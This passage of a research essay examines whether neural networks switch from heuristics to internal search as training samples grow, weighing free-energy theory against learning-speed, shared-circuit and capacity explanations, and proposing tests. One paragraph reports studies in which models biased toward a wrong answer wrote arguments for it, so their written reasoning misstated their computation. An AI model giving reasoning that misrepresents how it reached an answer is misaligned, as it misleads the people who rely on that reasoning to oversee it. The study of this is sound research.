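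This counts as planning under the causal test, but only one word ahead, and it needn't involve search. The model may retrieve "accountant" directly from the description and then choose the matching article. The rhyme experiments come closer to showing search, since "rabbit" and "habit" are both candidates, but nobody has shown that a model works out where several endings would lead and compares them.

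Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after exhausting simpler ways to reduce the loss. They also think that pretraining rewards planning only weakly, because the training text supplies the correct article even if the model predicted the wrong one. A model that doesn't plan ahead to "accountant" has a higher loss on "an", but it can still predict "accountant" easily once the text supplies "an".

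Even so, a small saving adds up over many tokens. Suppose that planning articles saves 0.5 nats once in every 10,000 tokens. With equal constants, the posterior favours the planning mechanism at 10⁹ tokens if it adds less than about 2,400 to λ, and at 10¹³ tokens if it adds less than about 17 million. A shortage of data therefore seems unlikely to explain the failures of small models trained on trillions of tokens. Hanna and Ameisen's explanation is that small models lack the capacity to learn every useful mechanism, so they learn the ones that reduce the loss most.

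### Heuristics in arithmetic and search in graphs

Nikankin and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models do arithmetic with many overlapping heuristics, rather than with an exact general method such as adding column by column and carrying. One neuron might respond when the answer lies between 150 and 180, and another when it ends in 4. Each neuron raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern, and the correct answer gets the highest total. Sandmann and colleagues contrast this result with the evidence for learned algorithms.

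Nikankin and colleagues found that these heuristics already accounted for most of the models' accuracy early in training. The case is evidence against the idea that a general mechanism must displace heuristics once there is plenty of data. It is weaker evidence about search, because addition doesn't require comparing alternatives.

Finding a path through a graph (a set of points joined by links) does require search. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers on this task with practically unlimited new graphs. With a suitable mix of training graphs, the networks learned to search by computing the set of points reachable from each point. Each layer expanded these sets by merging them. If every layer doubles the distance covered, six layers can cover paths of up to 64 links.

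As the graphs got larger, the networks had more trouble learning the task, and neither adding parameters nor writing out the steps solved the problem. New graphs were always available, so the difficulty can't have come from a lack of samples. The architecture allowed the networks to search, but training often failed to find the weights that would make them do so, and free energy doesn't measure that kind of obstacle.

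### What changed when search appeared

The claim concerns the number of training samples, n. Most of these studies varied something else, or examined only finished networks.

| Case | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Training time, and with it experience | Planning appeared early in training |
| Chess | Nothing that would show when look-ahead develops | Unknown |
| Choosing "a" or "an" | Parameters | Larger models planned more reliably |
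| Rhyme at the line break | Parameters and model family | Only Gemma-3-27B relied on it |
| Arithmetic | Training time | Heuristics dominated from early on |
| Paths in graphs | Training graphs, graph size and parameters | Suitable graphs helped; extra parameters didn't rescue large graphs |

Only the Sokoban and arithmetic studies examined networks during training, and their results point in opposite directions. Bush and colleagues examined the Sokoban agent after every million moves for the first 50 million. The agent began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once it represented its plans well. This is the best evidence that search can develop as a network gains experience. But the agent also took more gradient steps and saw more levels as it trained, so the experiment doesn't isolate n. It also doesn't show that the agent first had a competent set of heuristics that search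 then replaced.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a similar agent sometimes paces in cycles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute, and that training encourages this. But more training needn't always favour search, because the agent might later learn heuristics that let it solve easier levels without long planning.

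Architecture probably matters too, since the Sokoban agent is recurrent: it runs the same layers repeatedly, so it can extend a route many times with one set of weights. However, Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in an agent without recurrent layers, so recurrence may not be essential. They leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

The chess network had an unusual advantage because its training targets came from a tree search. For each position, it learned to predict how often the search would try each move. A network that looks ahead can match those targets better than one that doesn't. Ordinary text, by contrast, rarely records the alternatives its author considered and rejected.

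### Search in written reasoning

A standard transformer chooses each token using a fixed number of layers, which limits how far it can search internally. Leela's look-ahead, for example, seems to end at about the seventh move. A language model can get past this limit by writing out its reasoning. It can list several approaches, try one, and go back if it reaches a contradiction. Because the text stores the candidates and results, the network only has to propose the next step and judge the last one, and heuristics may do both well enough.

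Written search can therefore reduce the pressure for internal search. Suppose internal search adds a million to λ and raises the average reward by 0.1 when the model has to answer at once. With equal constants, the posterior favours internal search after about 190 million attempts. If the model can write out its reasoning, internal search might add only 0.001 to the average reward, and the posterior would then favour it only after about 24 billion attempts.

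But search written out in chains of reasoning could also help create internal search. Sandmann and colleagues compare a reasoning model to the network in a chess engine, because the model guides a search through possible chains of reasoning and reinforcement learning then trains the model on the successful ones. If developers trained a model to give the final answers without the chains, its task would resemble Leela's. Leela seems to have learned both to look ahead internally and to use heuristics. The model might also learn to look ahead, or it might just learn more heuristics about which answers tend to be right.

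Written reasoning isn't a complete record of the computation, either. Maar and colleagues point to experiments in which researchers biased a model towards a wrong answer and the model wrote an argument for it. The model's computation must have favoured that answer before it wrote the argument, but a simple heuristic could have caused that. A model that solves a hard problem without visible reasoning isn't necessarily searching internally, because good heuristics or a long chain of internal steps that never compares alternatives could produce the same answer.

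## Other explanations of the crossovers and the tests that would separate them

A network may switch from one mechanism to another for reasons other than free energy. One mechanism may be learned faster than the other, depend on parts built for the other, or last because the network has no room for both. These explanations often predict the same switch, but they predict different results when researchers change the learning speed, the training data or the size of the network.

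### Circuits that learn at different speeds

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, explain the switch as a race between memorizing labels and copying them. Their one-layer transformer reads 100 items, each labelled +1 or −1, and must then label one of those items when it appears again without its label. The items come from a list of K, whose labels are assigned at random before training and stay fixed. The network can memorize the K labels or copy the label from the sequence, which also works for new items. It memorizes when K is far below 10,000 and copies when K is far above it.

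In their simplified model, a feedforward part memorizes, an attention head copies, and the network adds their scores. The number β measures how strongly the head attends to the matching item, and w how strongly it passes on that item's label. Early in training they change at the rates

dβ/dt = (c/N) w e^β and dw/dt = (c/N)(e^β − c₂w),

where N is the number of labelled items in the sequence, c₂ lies between 0 and 1, and c is the average probability that the memorizing part still gives to the wrong label. As memorizing improves, c falls towards zero and the head stops learning. Copying therefore develops only if it gets going before memorizing has removed most of the errors.

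Learning to copy takes time proportional to N. In separate runs that trained only the feedforward part, memorization time grew as K^0.7. Equating the two times predicts a threshold K proportional to N^1.43, and the threshold in the full transformer grew as N^1.41. Free energy could also produce a threshold, because the λ of a memorizing network should rise with K. But both mechanisms can fit the training labels almost perfectly, and a longer sequence only requires the head to attend more sharply, so it is hard to see why the free energy threshold would rise about 2.7-fold whenever N doubles.

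Among about 250 networks trained near the threshold from different random starts, some learned to copy early and the rest never did. This split is weak evidence for a race, because independent draws from a posterior at its crossover would also divide between the two solutions.

Gibson and colleagues ran a cleaner test on their Markov-chain networks. They scaled down the gradients of the attention weights that the general, transition-counting circuit needs, without changing what the network computes for any given weights. The lower threshold, normally about 94 chains, roughly doubled. Free energy can't explain this shift, because the posterior depends on the data, the prior and the network's outputs, none of which changed. In another experiment, they included the chain's identity in the network's input, which made memorizing faster, and the threshold rose tenfold. However, changing the input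 also changes the free energy.

A race explains less well why a network later loses its general solution. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, this happens only with a penalty on w, which shrinks the copying head once memorizing has made it unnecessary. Carroll and colleagues used no weight decay, and their networks still moved away from ridge regression. Memorizing had the lower loss in that experiment, which is enough to explain why gradient descent moved towards it.

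### Strategies that share parts

Nguyen and Reddy assume that the two circuits are independent. But in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found two strategies that share most of a layer. Their two-layer transformer sees two handwritten characters with labels, then must label a new image of one of them. There are 12,800 kinds of character, and each keeps its label throughout training. The network first learns to copy the label of the matching image. Later it recalls the character's label from training and searches the sequence for that label, regardless of which image the label accompanies.

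Both strategies use nearly the same second layer, but the first layer plays a different role in each. When Singh and colleagues put the final second-layer weights into earlier checkpoints, the network's behaviour hardly changed, except very early in training.

The researchers then reshuffled the labels for every sequence, so that recall was useless and only copying could work. The free energy account would predict a stronger preference for copying, because recall now has a high loss. Instead, networks trained from scratch on the reshuffled data got stuck on a long plateau, although networks trained on the original data had learned to copy quickly. When the researchers supplied the second layer from a finished run on the original data and held it fixed, copying appeared quickly. Learning recall, the slower strategy, had produced parts that copying needed. The plateau shows that removing a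 rival strategy can delay a general mechanism, but it concerns the speed of learning, so it doesn't show that the posterior favours anything other than copying. A planner might likewise depend on heuristics for scoring positions, and training data that made those heuristics useless could make search harder to learn.

Singh and colleagues summarize the interaction in a toy model with the loss

(E₁ + μ)E₂ + α|a|²|d|².

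E₁ and E₂ are the errors of copying and recall, a and d are the weights that only one of them uses, and other weights serve both. The last term makes the strategies compete, and μ is a handicap for copying. If a has 20 entries and d has 160, the model learns copying first but later loses it. Without the handicap, copying lasts. The researchers removed the handicap from the real task by showing exactly the same image in the sequence and in the question. Copying then persisted in the small network and showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer one. This result doesn't separate the accounts, because the change also removes recall's advantage in loss, so free energy would also predict that copying lasts longer.

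### Limited capacity

A network may also generalize because it can't store all its tasks. To test this, Nguyen and Reddy add up c, the remaining error of the memorizing part, over all of training. If the total is finite, the network can memorize everything and the threshold depends on learning speed. If the total grows without limit, some error always remains, so copying always has time to develop. The total was finite for lists of 500 to 50,000 items, so capacity did not set their threshold of about 10,000 items.

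The data can also make the total infinite. If the frequency of the k-th most common item falls no faster than 1/k, rare items that the network hasn't memorized dominate the loss. Word frequencies roughly follow this pattern, so text may favour general mechanisms even in a network with spare capacity.

Capacity seems to matter more for Gibson and colleagues' upper threshold of about 7,000 chains. Adding a layer to the part of their simplified circuit that computes the vector identifying the chain barely changed this threshold, so extra size should matter only if it relieves the bottleneck. They also found that, with enough chains and a vector of about 100 numbers or more, the memorizing circuit can generalize by storing the transition frequencies of the current sequence and predicting from those. A network can therefore start to generalize without switching circuits, and researchers who looked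 only at its predictions would not notice that the circuit was the same.

If capacity keeps a network on the general solution, no amount of data will move it to a specialized one, whereas free energy eventually favours any specialized solution with lower loss that the network can represent. Carroll and colleagues' regression networks stayed with ridge at 362 rules. Because each of their lists contains the shorter ones, researchers could take a network that has memorized 128 rules and extend its list in small steps to 362. If its final loss were clearly below that of ridge, capacity couldn't be the reason the original networks stayed with ridge. Otherwise the result would be inconclusive, because SGD might have missed a solution that exists.

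*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) argues that the general solution is approximately a low-degree truncation of the memorizing one, rather than a competitor to it. A network that is still learning to memorize therefore generalizes on the way. For example, a Gaussian distribution is completely described by its mean and covariance, so a network that had learned only these two features of a list of Gaussian rules would predict much as ridge regression does. If this is right, the early generalization is underfitting, and there is no crossover between separate regions to calculate. This explanation fits the Markov-chain networks less well, because Gibson and colleagues traced two different circuits there. One looks up earlier occurrences of the current state, and the other averages over the whole sequence.

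The table shows what each account predicts for changes that researchers could make.

| Change | Free energy | Different speeds | Shared parts | Limited capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow only the general circuit's learning | Same crossover | General solution needs more tasks to win | General solution may miss its chance | Same limit |
| Make the specialized strategy useless | General solution favoured | General solution learns sooner | General solution may learn later | No need for storage |
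| Widen the network | Depends on λ and the constants | Depends on which circuit speeds up | Depends on the shared layer | Limit rises if width is the bottleneck |
| Keep adding samples | Lower loss wins eventually | An early winner can persist | Lower loss tends to win | General solution stays above the limit |

### A task with two known solutions

The most direct test of the claim needs a task where we know how well both search and a heuristic perform. Suppose a network is given three first moves, each followed by three second moves, with a value on every move. It has to output the first move of the two-step route with the highest total value. Search adds the values along each of the nine routes and picks the first move of the best one. The heuristic picks the first move with the highest value. The experimenters can control the difference in loss between the two methods by choosing how often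 the second step changes the answer.

They could write each solution into the same small architecture, train it until its loss settles, and check that it still works as intended. Besides the loss and λ, they would need the constant. That requires the whole free energy, which for a region U is

F = −log φ(U) + ∫₀¹ E_t[nLₙ] dt.

Here φ(U) is the region's prior probability, and E_t is the average over weights in the region when the likelihood is raised to the power t. Subtracting nL and λ log n leaves the constant and the small multiplicity term. Deciding where each region ends is the hard part, because at small t the sampler spreads over the whole region.

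The researchers would publish a predicted n* before training anything else. If search had a λ higher by 50 and a loss lower by 0.01 nats, with equal constants, n* would be about 54,500. Halving the loss gap should raise it to about 117,000. The claim would gain support if both the posterior and SGD switched from the heuristic to search near these values, and if slowing the search circuit's gradients did not move the switch. It would lose support if SGD kept the heuristic far beyond n*, or if the switch moved with learning speed but not with the loss gap. A third solution, such as adding the average of the second moves to each first move, could confound the comparison, so the researchers would have to check for other solutions.

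This is feasible for networks with up to perhaps a few thousand parameters. Chen and colleagues did something close to it with polygons, where the posterior switched near the predicted n but SGD never did. Cullen and colleagues derived λ for two solutions to modular addition, but they didn't combine it with the constants to predict a crossover. Neither task involves search.

Lakkapragada checked estimates of λ on products of matrices with rank r, where λ should be 100r − 0.5r², and the fitted curve was about 87r − 0.43r². The same bias of about 13% in both solutions would keep their order and make the predicted n* somewhat too low. A bias that differed between solutions would be worse. Lakkapragada's estimates for polynomials were also below the theoretical value, probably because high powers of small numbers barely affect the loss and the sampler doesn't detect them. He suggests instead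 that inputs between −1 and 1 make different polynomials equivalent, but different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval. The sampler could also miss the effects of weakly constrained weights, so a planner with many of them could look too degenerate.

### Samples and tasks, one at a time

Another experiment would vary the number of samples n with the set of M tasks fixed, and then vary M with n fixed. If more samples alone moved networks from heuristics to search, that would support the claim. If extra tasks favoured search but extra samples had no effect or favoured heuristics, the result would count against the claim and better fit Hubinger and colleagues' argument about task diversity.

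This test is easy to run on small networks, and the regression experiments come close to it. But every sequence in those experiments is new, so the number of samples rises with training length. To separate the two, researchers would have to train networks on fixed data sets of different sizes, continuing each run until the solution stops changing.

If every run stops after the same number of updates, a larger data set could appear to favour heuristics merely because search then takes more updates to learn. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) trained small transformers to fill in the score table that biologists use to align two sequences. With an intermediate amount of data, the networks needed the fewest updates to reach high accuracy on new examples, and larger data sets slowed them down. Simpler tasks suggest one reason. In Rule 90, each cell's new value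 depends on whether its two neighbours differ, so neither neighbour alone predicts it. In a small sample, chance correlations make single neighbours slightly predictive, and these hints weaken as the data grow. When So and colleagues added such hints deliberately, the networks generalized sooner, even on unbiased test data.

A switch caused by n alone wouldn't establish that λ is the right measure of complexity. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses description length to make the same prediction, that a learner moves to more predictive models as samples accumulate, however complex those models are. To tell the theories apart, researchers would need solutions that rank differently by program length than by λ.

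### From small networks to larger ones

To be useful for forecasting, a theory has to predict how networks it hasn't been fitted to will behave. Researchers could measure the differences in loss, λ and the constant at several small sizes, extrapolate them, and predict when a network ten or a hundred times larger will switch. The claim would gain support if this forecast beat a simple extrapolation of the observed switching times. It would be weakened if the quantities had to be refitted at every size or if a speed-based formula predicted the switch better.

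Nguyen and Reddy set a standard here, since they predicted how the threshold grows with sequence length from separate memorization runs. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues also predicted held-out runs, but they fitted it separately at each width. By that formula, a network moves from the general to the memorizing solution after

N* = [(K_mem^β − K_gen^β) log 2 / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

training steps. Given the trend they found in β, they could extrapolate it to a wider network and publish N* before training that network.

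Small errors would change N* substantially. If α is 0.5, K_mem is 10,000 and K_gen is negligible, raising β from 0.50 to 0.55 raises N* about 2.5-fold. The experiment is still feasible for transformers that learn regression or Markov chains, at sizes well beyond those studied so far, but not for language models, because nobody knows how to count the tasks in text.

### A fall in the LLC when search appears

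In a language model, researchers could look for a moment when the LLC falls, the loss stays level and a search circuit takes over from the heuristics. The loss of the whole model rarely stays level, so they would have to use a fixed set of prompts on which performance had stopped improving. They would also have to show that disabling the search circuit does little harm before the change and a lot afterwards, with the reverse for the heuristics. These results would support the version of the claim that relies on degeneracy, while a search circuit that appeared as the loss fell and the LLC rose would count against it.

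A fall in the LLC isn't enough evidence unless the circuit is also found, because Carroll and colleagues saw the LLC fall late in training regardless of the number of rules. The search for a circuit could begin now with Pythia's 154 checkpoints, but current LLC estimators are so coarse at that scale that failing to detect a fall would be weak evidence. No one appears to have tried the full test.

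The Sokoban agents are a better place to start because researchers already know much of their planning circuit and can save checkpoints as it develops. Sokoban is also deterministic, so an agent that can represent an optimal policy meets the main condition of Elliott and colleagues' theorem, and regret can then take the place of loss.

If a fall did coincide with planning, an intervention could test whether one caused the other. *Patterning* connects changes in the training data to changes in a network's structure and uses the LLC as one of its targets. Researchers could look for data that lower the λ of the planning solution without changing how well it or the heuristics perform. If degeneracy causes the switch to planning, agents trained on those data should start to plan sooner.
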